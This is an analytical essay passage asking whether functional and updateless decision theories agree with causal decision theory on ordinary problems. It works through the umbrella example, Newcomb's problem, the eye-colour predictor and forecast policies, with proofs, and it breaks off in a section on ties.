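# Do updateless and functional decision theories agree with causal decision theory on ordinary problems?

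## The theories and the claim that they agree

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will result from her choice. Its two established schools, causal and evidential decision theory, give the same advice on most everyday choices but disagree on a family of peculiar problems. Since 2009 a few writers, most of them outside university philosophy, have proposed two more theories, functional and updateless decision theory. These writers claim that the new theories handle the peculiar problems better without changing the advice on ordinary ones.

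Here is an ordinary one. A woman is about to leave the house. She has seen no forecast and puts the chance of rain at 0.3. On a scale that measures her own preferences, having the umbrella in the rain is worth 7 and carrying it about on a dry day is worth 8. Getting soaked is worth 0, and a dry walk with free hands is worth 10. To compare the two acts she weights each figure by its probability and adds:

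- taking the umbrella: 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.7
- leaving it at home: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0

So she should take it. The figures are utilities, and the weighted average is the act's expected utility. According to all four theories, she should choose the act with the higher expected utility.

An umbrella has no effect on the weather, so the same probability, 0.3, applies to both acts. In other decisions, the probabilities depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and so does not study. He wrongly treats his chance of passing as fixed, when studying would raise it. The weights therefore have to be the probabilities of the outcomes *given the act*, and the theories differ over what "given" means.

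### Four theories

According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by what it is evidence for. The agent works out what she would expect if she learned that she had performed each act, and picks the act that would be the best news. An act can be evidence for an outcome without causing it, just as getting heads with a coin of unknown bias is some evidence that the next toss will be heads too, though the first toss doesn't affect the second. Unlike causal decision theory, EDT counts this kind of evidence when evaluating acts. The difference usually doesn't change which act is recommended, because acts that produce good results are also good news. Studying, for example, helps a student pass and is also a sign that he will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy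 calls the two qualities efficacy and auspiciousness, and says they often go together.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both will display 7336. Neither display causes the other, but both depend on the result of the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Coincidental similarity is not enough for it. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision like the sum, as the output of a function that may be computed in more than one place. On their theory, the agent should choose the output that would have the best results, counting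 everything that depends on that output.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) instead changes how an agent uses her observations. On the usual account, she observes the world, updates her beliefs, and then chooses an action. Under UDT, she chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every observation she might make. She picks the policy that is best by the probabilities she held before observing anything, then takes the action it assigns to what she actually observed. The woman with no forecast has nothing to observe, so for her choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action.

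Both newer theories descend from timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, added nodes to the diagrams statisticians use to represent causes and effects. These nodes stand for the results of computations, including the agent's own decision. People on the web forum LessWrong were discussing the idea before the paper appeared. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, had little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon, and assembled an alternative from the forum's ideas and some of his own. Dai's agent is a program that knows its own source code. When it receives an input, it works out what would follow from each possible output in every world-program it cares about. It never discards the worlds that its input has ruled out. This became known as updateless decision theory, and a later refinement had the agent explicitly choose a whole policy.

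The terms "updateless" and "functional" overlap somewhat. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that selects policies. They present the version that selects actions because it is easier to follow and, as far as they can tell, differs only in some problems with several agents. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* includes policies in the formula from the start, and so classes FDT as updateless.

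### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that divides the theories, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that was right in 99% of earlier cases forecast her choice some time ago and has since left. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

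| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

CDT recommends taking both boxes, because nothing she does now can alter their contents and taking both yields $1,000 more in either column. Standard EDT recommends taking one box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is inside. FDT also recommends one box, but for a different reason. An accurate predictor must have used some model of how the agent decides, so her decision function has in effect run twice, once in the predictor's model and once in her own head. If its output is "one box", the million is very probably there. UDT recommends one box too, because an agent choosing her policy before the prediction would choose to leave the $1,000.

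Causal theorists accept that people who take one box tend to leave richer, but they reply that the predictor is rewarding irrationality and that such rewards prove nothing about what is rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal theorist can also accept that it would be wise to cultivate a disposition to take one box, if there is time before the prediction, and still hold that the act itself is a mistake. Problems like this one, in which something relevant to the payoff is linked to the agent's decision without her act causing it, are called Newcomb-like problems.

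### What the claim of agreement amounts to

Yudkowsky and Soares claim near the start of their paper that FDT gives the same prescriptions as CDT and EDT in "simple settings", by which they mean settings where events correlate with the agent's act when, and only when, the act causes them. The umbrella decision is a simple setting because staying dry correlates with taking the umbrella and is caused by it, while rain is neither correlated with taking the umbrella nor caused by it. Newcomb's problem is not a simple setting because the million correlates with taking one box but is not caused by it.

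In *Updateless decision theories* (2016), Yudkowsky makes a similar but slightly different claim about updateless theories. He compares choosing a policy outright with updating on one's observations and then choosing, and says that "in normal problems" the two yield identical policies. Causal and evidential theorists both update, so this claim alone does not establish that UDT agrees with CDT. That would also require showing that the two theories evaluate the consequences of a choice in the same way. The one-paragraph entry also doesn't explain what makes a problem normal. If a normal problem were just one on which the theories agree, the claim would be true by definition and uninformative. It needs a description of ordinary problems that does not mention agreement, and the 2017 paper does at least offer one.

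Dai had already worked through an example in which someone draws balls one by one from an urn that holds five red and five white. Before each draw, a program must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it scores better the more probability it gives to the colour that appears. The textbook method is to update after every draw, which gives 1/2 for the first ball, 4/9 if that one was red, and 3/8 if the second was red as well. Dai's program looks instead for the response to each history of draws that gives the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out. It should find those same fractions without explicitly updating. This one example doesn't prove a general result, but it makes it plausible that an agent can refuse to update without ignoring what it has seen.

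Critics of the new theories accept much of this. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes the three theories by which non-causal correlations they take into account. CDT considers none, EDT considers all, and FDT considers only those between the act and events that would have been different if the agent's algorithm had produced a different output. Apart from these, MacAskill says, FDT behaves just as CDT does. His concession carries some weight because he finds little else to say for FDT, but how much he concedes depends on how common such correlations are.

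The claim is that updateless and functional decision theories give the same verdicts as causal decision theory on ordinary problems. Whether this is true depends on definitions and logic, so once the class of ordinary problems is defined, a proof can establish the claim and a single counterexample within the class can refute it. It is easy to confuse this claim with two others.

A different thought is that a theory *must* agree with the familiar verdicts on ordinary problems if anyone is to accept it. This is a judgment about rationality, and it assumes that the familiar verdicts are correct. MacAskill reasons in this way from a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what each of her options would bring her should take the one that brings the most utility. He regards this as a constraint on any plausible decision theory, and argues that FDT breaks it. Yudkowsky and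 Soares use a constraint of the same general kind against a theory they invent as a joke, "alphabetical decision theory", which has the agent pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could reward exactly the people who follow it. That would not redeem the theory, they say, because we know beforehand that it gives bad answers in most other problems. (It does badly with the umbrella. "Leave" comes before "take".)

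The boldest of the three ideas is that agreement is a reason to *believe* the new theories. It does not follow from either of the others. CDT also passes the umbrella test, so passing it cannot by itself favour FDT over CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly base their case on how much utility FDT agents collect in Newcomb-like problems. In the 2010 paper, however, Yudkowsky does use the agreement as a premise. He argues that taking account of how one's disposition influences others changes nothing in problems where it has no influence, so always doing so has no obvious disadvantage. If there were a disadvantage, the influence would have to be large enough to outweigh it. Since he sees no disadvantage, he concludes that even a very slight influence is enough to make the causal calculation the wrong one. An ordinary case in which the new theory did worse would therefore damage his argument.

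### Fair problems and ordinary problems

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper also tries to identify which problems suit which theory by sorting them according to the mechanism that fixes the payoffs. A problem is *action-determined* if the only facts about the agent that the mechanism uses are the acts she has already performed. It is *decision-determined* if the only fact about her that the mechanism uses is the type of choice she makes in the problem, whether or not she has made it yet. Every action-determined problem can be rewritten as a decision-determined one, but not the reverse. In Newcomb's problem the mechanism uses the agent's type of decision twice, first when the predictor fills the box and again when she chooses, so the problem is decision-determined but not action-determined. Strictly, this is true only of the version now in use. Nozick added a footnote in which the predictor leaves the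 box empty for anyone who decides by tossing a coin, which makes the payoff depend on *how* she decides.

The definition concerns the mechanism because a record of past payoffs can hide what an outcome depends on. In Yudkowsky's example, everyone who took one vaccine was ill for a week, and everyone who took another was ill for a month. The outcome might still depend on genotype as well as the choice of vaccine, if only people of one genotype took the second vaccine and people of the other genotype would have been ill for a day after taking it.

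Yudkowsky describes an agent called Gloria to show what success on decision-determined problems would involve. She knows the payoff for each type of decision and always makes the decision of the best type. In Newcomb's problem, she takes one box. Yudkowsky says that on action-determined problems she chooses as a causal agent would, and that timeless decision theory also reduces to CDT there. This is a version of the agreement claim, made about action-determined problems rather than ordinary ones.

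Later writers more often use the term *fair* problems. The entry *fair problem class* on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research discussion, gives the example of an offer of $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y. The offer is fair because the reason for the choice makes no difference. It would be unfair if it paid the $10 only to people who chose X for alphabetical reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair when the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They conjecture that FDT matches or beats its rivals on all fair problems in which the agent's beliefs are accurate, but they admit that they cannot yet define fairness exactly. For example, someone could keep a copy of an FDT agent and punish anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment would depend only on how people act, but the FDT agent would always receive it.

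The class of fair problems is also wider for some theories than for others. Yudkowsky notes that for a timeless agent who updates, a fair problem is one whose payoff depends only on what she does given the observations she actually makes. For an updateless agent, the payoff may depend on what she would do given *any* observation. For example, a neighbour might hand a woman $10 on a dry morning if he judges that she would have lent him her umbrella on a wet one. An updateless agent can count this as fair, but an agent who has updated on the dry morning cannot, because the payoff depends on what she would do in a situation she is not in.

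A fair problem can fail to be ordinary. In an ordinary problem, the agent's decision affects the outcome only through the act it produces. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor does not care why anyone takes one box, yet CDT and FDT disagree about what to do in it. The theories can also agree on an unfair problem. Yudkowsky describes a predictor who hates the followers of some theory and empties the opaque box for them whatever they are going to choose. The contents then do not depend on the decision in any sense, so the theories agree that everybody should take both boxes. Fairness matters when one compares how rich different agents become.

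Whether a problem looks ordinary can also depend on which theory one already holds. Arbital calls it very nearly true that the new theories do as well as CDT on problems that are not Newcomb-like, and gives an example to explain the "nearly". Suppose a $20 bill is lying in the street, and two days ago a powerful predictor would have bombed an orphanage if the new theory's algorithm were one that picks the bill up. The predictor has no such rule for CDT. A CDT agent takes the bill and thinks that anyone else who took it would also have gained $20, because under CDT the outcome depends only on the act. An agent that follows the new theory leaves the bill, because it thinks that whether the orphanage was bombed depends on what its algorithm does.

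## Proof from the definitions: a single choice without observations

The agreement claim is easiest to prove for an agent who makes one choice and observes nothing beforehand, like the woman with the umbrella. Her policy is just her act, so a proof for FDT also covers UDT, as long as UDT evaluates outputs the way FDT does.

Yudkowsky and Soares write EDT, CDT and FDT as three equations that differ in one term. They state the agreement result in one sentence and say that it can be seen from the equations. The result does follow from them, and writing out the steps shows that EDT and FDT need different conditions to match CDT.

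### The three equations

Each theory tells the agent to choose the act a that makes a certain quantity as large as possible:

- EDT: E[V | ACT = a]
- CDT: E[V | do(ACT = a)]
- FDT: E[V | do(FDT(P, G) = a)]

V is the utility of the outcome, E is the expected value, and the bar means "given". ACT is a variable for what the agent physically does, and P stands for the agent's probabilities. G is a graph with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable depends on another. In CDT's graph, the arrows stand for causes. FDT's graph also has arrows for subjunctive dependence, like that of the two calculators on their sum.

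EDT needs no graph. The agent considers only the possibilities in which she does a, and averages the utility over those.

Under CDT she performs an intervention, an operation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised. To evaluate do(ACT = a), she sets ACT to a and cuts every arrow that leads into it. Then she follows the arrows that lead out and recomputes each variable she reaches. Every other variable keeps the probability it had before. A set of lecture slides, *Causal and Probabilistic Reasoning*, illustrates this with a garden sprinkler. Rain makes the lawn wet and also affects whether the sprinkler is on, perhaps because the owner leaves it off in wet weather. Someone who *sees* the sprinkler running therefore learns something about the rain. Someone who turns it on herself learns nothing about the rain, so she should work out the chance of a wet lawn as follows, adding up the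 cases of rain and no rain:

P(wet | do(sprinkler = on)) = Σ P(wet | sprinkler = on, rain) × P(rain)

For the person who only sees the sprinkler running, the last factor would be P(rain | sprinkler = on), and the rest of the sum would stay the same.

FDT applies the same operation to a different node, FDT(P, G), which represents the output of the agent's decision function when it runs on her probabilities and her graph. An FDT agent imagines her calculation coming out differently, rather than her body doing something else as a CDT agent does. This looks circular, because the model now contains a variable whose name refers to the model. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agent needs a name for the output but doesn't need to know its value in advance. They add that a theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

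In "Functional Decision Theory", Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred an operator that supposes any logical sentence to be true and works out what would follow. They do not know how to define one, so they use Pearl's do-operator and require the agent to already have the graph it acts on.

### The proof

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the three quantities are equal whenever the act causes all its correlations with other variables, except the one with the decision function that produces it.

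To prove this, we write the payoff as V = f(ACT, Z), where f gives the utility of each combination of act and background Z. The background is everything that affects the payoff and that the act does not cause, except the decision function. In the umbrella example, Z is the weather and f lists the four utilities.

Anything the act does cause has to go into f. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has a student who gives herself a 0.9 chance of passing an exam if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. Passing can't be part of Z, since studying affects it, but Z can describe which kind of student she is. If no student would pass only by not studying, there are three kinds: those who would pass either way (0.2), those who would pass only if they studied (0.7) and those who would fail either way (0.1). In the chapter, passing is worth 1 if she studies and 5 if she doesn't,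 and failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. The chapter gets the same figures directly from the chances of passing.

Now take any act a. Under each theory the agent averages f(a, z) over the possible backgrounds z, and only the weights differ:

- EDT: Σ P(Z = z | ACT = a) × f(a, z)
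- CDT: Σ P(Z = z) × f(a, z)
- FDT: Σ P(Z = z | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × f(a, z)

CDT weights the background states by their unconditional probabilities, because intervening on the act changes only what is downstream of it, and nothing in Z is downstream. In the line for FDT, we assume that the agent does what her decision function outputs, so setting the output to a also sets the act to a.

EDT therefore matches CDT when the background is statistically independent of the act, meaning that P(Z = z | ACT = a) = P(Z = z) for every act a and background z.

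FDT matches CDT when setting the function's output does not affect the background, Z. This holds if no chain of arrows leads from the decision function to Z. Such a chain would be a side path, since it would run from the decision to the payoff without passing through the act. If there is no side path and the background is also independent of the act, all three sums have the same weights. Every act then has the same value under all three theories, so their verdicts agree.

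Yudkowsky and Soares need only one condition because a side path normally makes the background correlate with the act without the act causing the correlation. An agent who is certain that she will take one box in Newcomb's problem is an exception. For her the act never varies, so it correlates with nothing and their condition holds, but CDT and FDT still disagree about what she should do. The proof therefore has to assume that the agent gives every available act nonzero probability, or state the condition for FDT in terms of the graph, where the existence of a side path doesn't depend on what she expects to do.

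EDT needs the assumption in any case. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who can pick up either $1 or $100 and is sure that she will take the $1. Because she gives taking the $100 zero probability, she has no probabilities conditional on that act. EDT therefore leaves it out of the comparison, and she takes the $1. So EDT disagrees with both of the other theories even in this ordinary choice.

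The umbrella case raises no such difficulty if the woman thinks she might either take the umbrella or leave it. EDT uses the probability of rain given each act, which is 0.3 for both because she has no clue about the weather that might sway her. CDT and FDT also use 0.3, because the weather depends neither on her act nor on how she decides. All three theories therefore give the original values of 7.7 for taking the umbrella and 7.0 for leaving it.

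In any town with weather forecasts, umbrellas correlate with rain because people have heard the forecast. The woman hasn't heard it, and the probabilities in the proof are the agent's own, so her neighbours' figures are wrong for her. Suppose it rains on 70% of the occasions when someone in the town takes an umbrella and on 10% of the occasions when someone leaves it at home. If she put those figures into the formula for EDT, taking the umbrella would be worth 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.3 and leaving it 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.0. She would leave it at home, even though her choice doesn't affect the rain. If some hidden influence did make her own choice correlate with the weather in this way, only EDT's verdict would change. Under CDT and FDT she would still use 0.3 as the probability of rain.

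### Newcomb's problem

*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) points out that EDT and CDT agree in Newcomb's problem if there is no predictor. The choice is then no evidence about whether the million is there, and taking both boxes gains $1,000 either way. FDT also recommends taking both boxes, because the agent's decision procedure affects the payoff only through the choice itself.

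Now bring in a predictor who models the agent and is right 99% of the time. The background Z is whether the opaque box is full. Under EDT, the agent conditions on each act:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

(Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for one box at this point.) Under FDT, she sets the output of her decision function instead. The probability of a full box is 0.99 if she sets the output to "one box" and 0.01 if she sets it to "both boxes", so the sums are the same as for EDT.

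Under CDT, she leaves the probability that the box is full at whatever she thinks it is, say p:

- one box: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Both boxes come out $1,000 ahead for every p.

Both conditions of the proof fail here. EDT departs from CDT because the contents of the box are not statistically independent of the act. FDT also departs from CDT, because a side path runs from the decision function through the prediction to the box.

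The theories can still give the same verdict when the conditions fail, because the proof shows that they assign equal values to each option, while agreement requires only that they rank the same option first. If the predictor is right with probability q, then under EDT and FDT one box is worth $1,000,000 × q and both boxes are worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × q. Taking one box is better only if q is above 0.5005. With a predictor who is right 50.04% of the time, there is a correlation and a side path, but all three theories still recommend both boxes. The threshold depends on the stakes, and it is close to 50% here because the sum in the transparent box is small compared with the million. If the transparent box held $500,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time before the theories disagreed.

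### Correlation without a side path

A predictor can be accurate without creating a side path. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and that the predictor bases its prediction on eye colour alone. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this will take both boxes, because her eye colour doesn't depend on how she decides.

As it stands, though, the example does not separate FDT from EDT. If the agent knows that her eyes are blue, she already knows what the predictor forecast, and her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, so an EDT agent would also take both boxes. Philosophers call this sort of knowledge a tickle. In Huttegger's illustration, the agent feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once she has checked for the tickle, the contents are statistically independent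 of her act, and EDT again agrees with CDT.

EDT gives a different answer from CDT and FDT if the agent has never learned the colour of her own eyes. Suppose that half the population has blue eyes and half has brown, and that 99% of brown-eyed people take one box. Taking one box is then strong evidence that her eyes are brown and that the box is full. If she regards herself as a typical member of this population, the EDT values are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, as before. Under CDT and FDT, the probability of a full box stays at one half, so one box is worth $500,000 and both are worth $501,000.

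| What settles whether the opaque box is full | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toss of a fair coin | both boxes | both boxes | both boxes |
| Her eye colour, which she doesn't know | one box | both boxes | both boxes |
| A model of how she decides | one box | both boxes | one box |

FDT agrees with CDT in both the coin case and the eye-colour case, but EDT agrees with them only in the coin case. The smoking lesion, a well-known problem in which a hidden condition causes both smoking and cancer, has much the same structure as the eye-colour case. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim less than they could when they describe FDT as agreeing with CDT *and* EDT in simple settings. Whether FDT agrees with CDT depends only on side paths, not on mere correlations, however strong they are.

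### Where the graph comes from

The agent's probabilities are the same in the eye-colour case as in the case where the predictor models her. In both, someone who takes one box finds it full 99% of the time, and no one could use a record of past games to tell which case it came from. FDT still recommends opposite choices in the two cases, entirely because their graphs differ.

The defenders of FDT seem to have noticed this between drafts. In the conference version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) inferred from the predictor's accuracy that she must be running an algorithm very like the agent's. The journal version drops this inference and assumes that the prediction depends on the agent's algorithm. It also adds the eye-colour predictor to show what happens when it doesn't.

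The proof takes the graph as given. This is fairly safe for causal arrows, because Pearl has explained how to infer them from observation and experiment. No comparable method exists for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding one "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and they are not sure that Pearl's framework can provide it.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody can run the experiment. One can turn on a sprinkler to see whether it wets the lawn, but nobody can make a function return a different output for the same input. If the agent's calculation outputs "one box", it does so by logical necessity, so asking what would have happened if it had output something else means asking about something impossible. Philosophers call such a question a counterpossible or, when the impossibility is logical, a logical counterfactual.

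The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes in *On Functional Decision Theory*, an edited version of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, that he knows of no good model of supposing something impossible. Mathematicians suppose something impossible when they prove a claim by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows from the false assumption, and everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT worked like that, supposing a different output would imply that the box is empty, that it holds a million, and that it holds a round square.

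Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They say mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also has a narrower task, since she need only ask how things like a predictor's forecast would change. This is a fair answer to the worry about round squares, since people plainly reason this way without accepting absurdities, but it leaves open which arrows to draw.

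Schwarz has another worry that bears directly on ordinary problems. A supposition about a mathematical function is not tied to one time or place. If FDT had given a different answer to one problem, would it also have given a different answer to another? If so, he says, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. Apply this to the umbrella. Supposing that the woman's decision function says "leave it" this morning may mean supposing that it says so on every similar morning. In that case a side path runs from her decision to all those other mornings, and the proof no longer applies. The verdict probably survives, since 7.7 beats 7.0 on each of them. But it survives because of the payoffs, and in a problem where one morning's choice affected the value of another's it might not. (Copies of the agent's algorithm in other heads would raise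 the same question.)

### Can the proof do without a theory of logical counterfactuals?

Levinstein and Soares concede that a full statement of FDT will require a theory of logical counterfactuals. But the abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls such a theory "not necessary for considering classic decision theory problems", and Levinstein and Soares say it is clear in all their cases what depends on the agent's algorithm.

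The umbrella proof doesn't seem to require a complete theory of logical counterfactuals. It uses only one fact about subjunctive dependence, that no side path leads from the decision to the weather, and any acceptable theory will presumably imply this. Similarly, people knew that umbrellas don't cause rain long before anyone had a good account of causation. We can also handle Newcomb's problem without a complete theory once we stipulate how the predictor works.

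But the proof assumes that there is no side path, and someone has to judge whether that is true. The conference version contains two cases where this is hard to judge, both from the existing literature on CDT.

Whether Andy Egan's Psychopath Button is an ordinary problem depends on what psychopathy is. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would prefer a world without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she very much wants to live. Under CDT, whether she is a psychopath is a background fact that her act cannot change. For FDT, Soares and Levinstein acknowledge "a variety of options". They prefer to define a psychopath as someone disposed to act in certain ways. Whether she is one then depends on her algorithm, so there is a side path. If psychopathy is instead a condition that partly controls what she does without depending on her algorithm,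 there is no side path.

The other is James Joyce's Murder Lesion, in which an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that strengthens their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Only 10% of the others can, and they always hit. A miss is worth −30, a hit 10, and not shooting 0. A causal theorist can draw an arrow from the lesion to the act and calculate from that graph. The graph doesn't work for FDT, because a lesion cannot alter the output of a fixed mathematical function. The lesion must either change which algorithm the agent runs or override the one she has, and the story doesn't specify which.

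Soares and Levinstein fill the gap by supposing that some people shoot or hold back automatically, whatever FDT recommends. Among the rest, whose choices FDT controls, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 and not shooting is worth 0, so FDT recommends shooting. They add that filling in the details differently can produce problems with different correct answers. A reader could therefore know all the causes and probabilities in Joyce's story and still not be able to tell what FDT recommends.

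## Proof from the definitions: choosing a plan and choosing after an observation

Most people check a forecast before deciding whether to take an umbrella. A causal agent and an updateless agent use different procedures to respond to the forecast, so a proof about agents who observe nothing doesn't show that these two will act alike after hearing it.

Yudkowsky and Soares write the procedures for CDT and FDT as follows, where OBS is a variable for what the agent observes and x is the observation she actually makes:

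- CDT: E[V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x]
- FDT: E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

The CDT agent updates by discarding every possibility in which she would have observed something other than x, then evaluates her acts by the probabilities that remain. The FDT agent keeps every possibility and uses the observation only to select where to intervene in her graph, which has a separate node for the output of her decision function on each possible input. After a forecast of rain, she imagines her function returning "take it" on the input "rain forecast" and averages over everything she thought possible at the start, including mornings with a dry forecast. A UDT agent chooses the outputs for all the inputs together, as a policy.

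The arithmetic shows that an agent who hears a forecast of rain takes the forecast into account, even though she still counts the mornings with a dry forecast.

### The umbrella with a forecast

Keep the earlier figures, and suppose that the forecast is right 80% of the time in both kinds of weather. Since rain has probability 0.3, the woman faces four possibilities:

- forecast of rain, and it rains: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
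- forecast of rain, and it stays dry: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14
- dry forecast, and it rains: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06
- dry forecast, and it stays dry: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

She has four policies to choose from. She evaluates each one by multiplying the probability of each case by the utility of what the policy would have her do in that case, then adding the results. For example, following the forecast yields 0.24 × 7 + 0.14 × 8 = 2.8 from the mornings with a forecast of rain, when she takes the umbrella, and 0.06 × 0 + 0.56 × 10 = 5.6 from the other mornings.

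| Policy | From mornings with a forecast of rain | From mornings with a dry forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella only after a forecast of rain | 2.8 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| Umbrella always | 2.8 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| Umbrella never | 1.4 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Umbrella only after a dry forecast | 1.4 | 4.9 | 6.3 |

An updateless agent therefore adopts the policy worth 8.4, and takes the umbrella if she hears a forecast of rain.

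An updating agent chooses after hearing the forecast, without making a plan first. When she hears a forecast of rain, she rules out the mornings with a dry forecast and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.38, so that they add up to 1. Rain now has probability 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. Taking the umbrella is worth 2.8 / 0.38, or about 7.4, and leaving it is worth 1.4 / 0.38, or about 3.7. After a dry forecast, the same steps give about 7.9 for taking it and 9.0 for leaving it. So she takes the umbrella after a forecast of rain and leaves it after a dry forecast, as she would under the best policy.

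This is because what she does after a forecast of rain changes the figure in only one of the table's two middle columns. When she updates, she ignores the column she can no longer affect and divides the other by a constant, and neither step can change which act ranks highest.

### The general proof

Write π for a policy and π(x) for the act it assigns to observation x. The value of a policy is the average of its results over all the observations the agent might make:

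value of π = Σ P(x | do(π)) × E[V | x, do(π)]

Here do(π) means that she intervenes on her policy. The umbrella problem has two features that make this sum easy to maximize:

- **Unaffected observations.** The probability of each observation is the same whatever her policy, so P(x | do(π)) = P(x).
- **Separate payoffs.** Once she has observed x, her policy affects the payoff only through the act it assigns to x, so E[V | x, do(π)] = E[V | x, do(ACT = π(x))].

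If a problem has both features, the value of the policy becomes

value of π = Σ P(x) × E[V | x, do(ACT = π(x))]

Each term now contains a single observation and the act assigned to it, so the agent can maximize the sum by choosing the best act for each observation separately. In the term for x, P(x) is a positive constant, so the best act is the one that maximizes E[V | x, do(ACT = a)]. A CDT agent maximizes the same quantity after observing x, so UDT and CDT give the same verdict.

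The proof also applies to FDT. Intervening on the output for x changes only the term for x, and the rest of the sum is the same for every act she compares. FDT's value for an act is therefore CDT's value multiplied by P(x), plus a constant.

The earlier result about a single choice is the special case in which only one observation is possible. The observations are then trivially unaffected, and the payoffs are separate exactly when there is no side path. We can also now define an ordinary problem without mentioning agreement, as one with unaffected observations and separate payoffs. Yudkowsky's remark that updating makes no difference "in normal problems" is true if he means "normal" in this sense.

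Dai gave the core of the argument in words in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. When his agent receives an input, it may find that some world-programs never call it with that input and don't depend on its output. It can ignore those programs when it compares outputs, so it doesn't need to set their probabilities to zero and rescale the rest. The proof also explains why his urn example works. The agent's predictions don't affect which balls are drawn, and each prediction changes only the score for one draw. After draws that leave k red balls among n, the agent should state the probability p that maximizes (k/n) log p + (1 − k/n) log(1 − p). The maximum is at p = k/n, as in the textbook method.

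When payoffs are not separate, it can matter whether the agent chooses each output on its own, as in the FDT formula, or chooses a whole policy at once. Suppose someone shows a red card to one copy of an agent and a green card to another, and each must name the number 1 or 2. They win a prize if they name different numbers. An agent considering only the input "red" may find both numbers equally good, as may an agent considering only "green", so both may say 1. An agent choosing a policy can pick "1 on red, 2 on green". The two methods can differ here because the value of an answer to the red card depends on the answer to the green one. Separate payoffs rule out this dependence, so the methods coincide.

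### A policy without logical counterfactuals

The proof requires the agent to intervene on her policy but leaves open what a policy is. For FDT and UDT, it is the output of a mathematical function, which raises the difficulties about counterpossibles. Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, avoids these difficulties by treating a policy as an ordinary cause. Its policy-based causal decision theory uses the same causal graph as CDT but intervenes on a node for the agent's policy, which has an arrow to the act, instead of on the act itself. Its expected utility formula has the same form as UDT's, but arrows in UDT's graph may also stand for logical relations.

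Barnett's theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the agent's policy causes both the act and the prediction. Barnett also applies the theory to a problem without a predictor, in which an agent must decide whether to sign up for a gym membership and is unsure whether she has already preregistered. Barnett gives preregistration the same probability under a policy of signing up as under a policy of refusing, so the expected utilities are the same as under CDT.

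This agreement depends on how finely one divides the policies. A critic could distinguish "preregister and sign" from "sign without preregistering". The agent's choice of policy would then settle whether she had preregistered, so intervening on that choice would change the probability that she had. Barnett replies that an agent cannot be genuinely uncertain about the earlier act if her policy controls it, so an agent who is uncertain should use the coarser division. The reply seems right for this case, but it means that whether her problem counts as ordinary depends partly on what she treats as under her policy's control.

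### Ties and impossible observations

The proof shows that the two theories permit the same acts. If two acts tie for best after some observation, both theories permit either, so two agents may act differently whether they follow the same theory or different ones.

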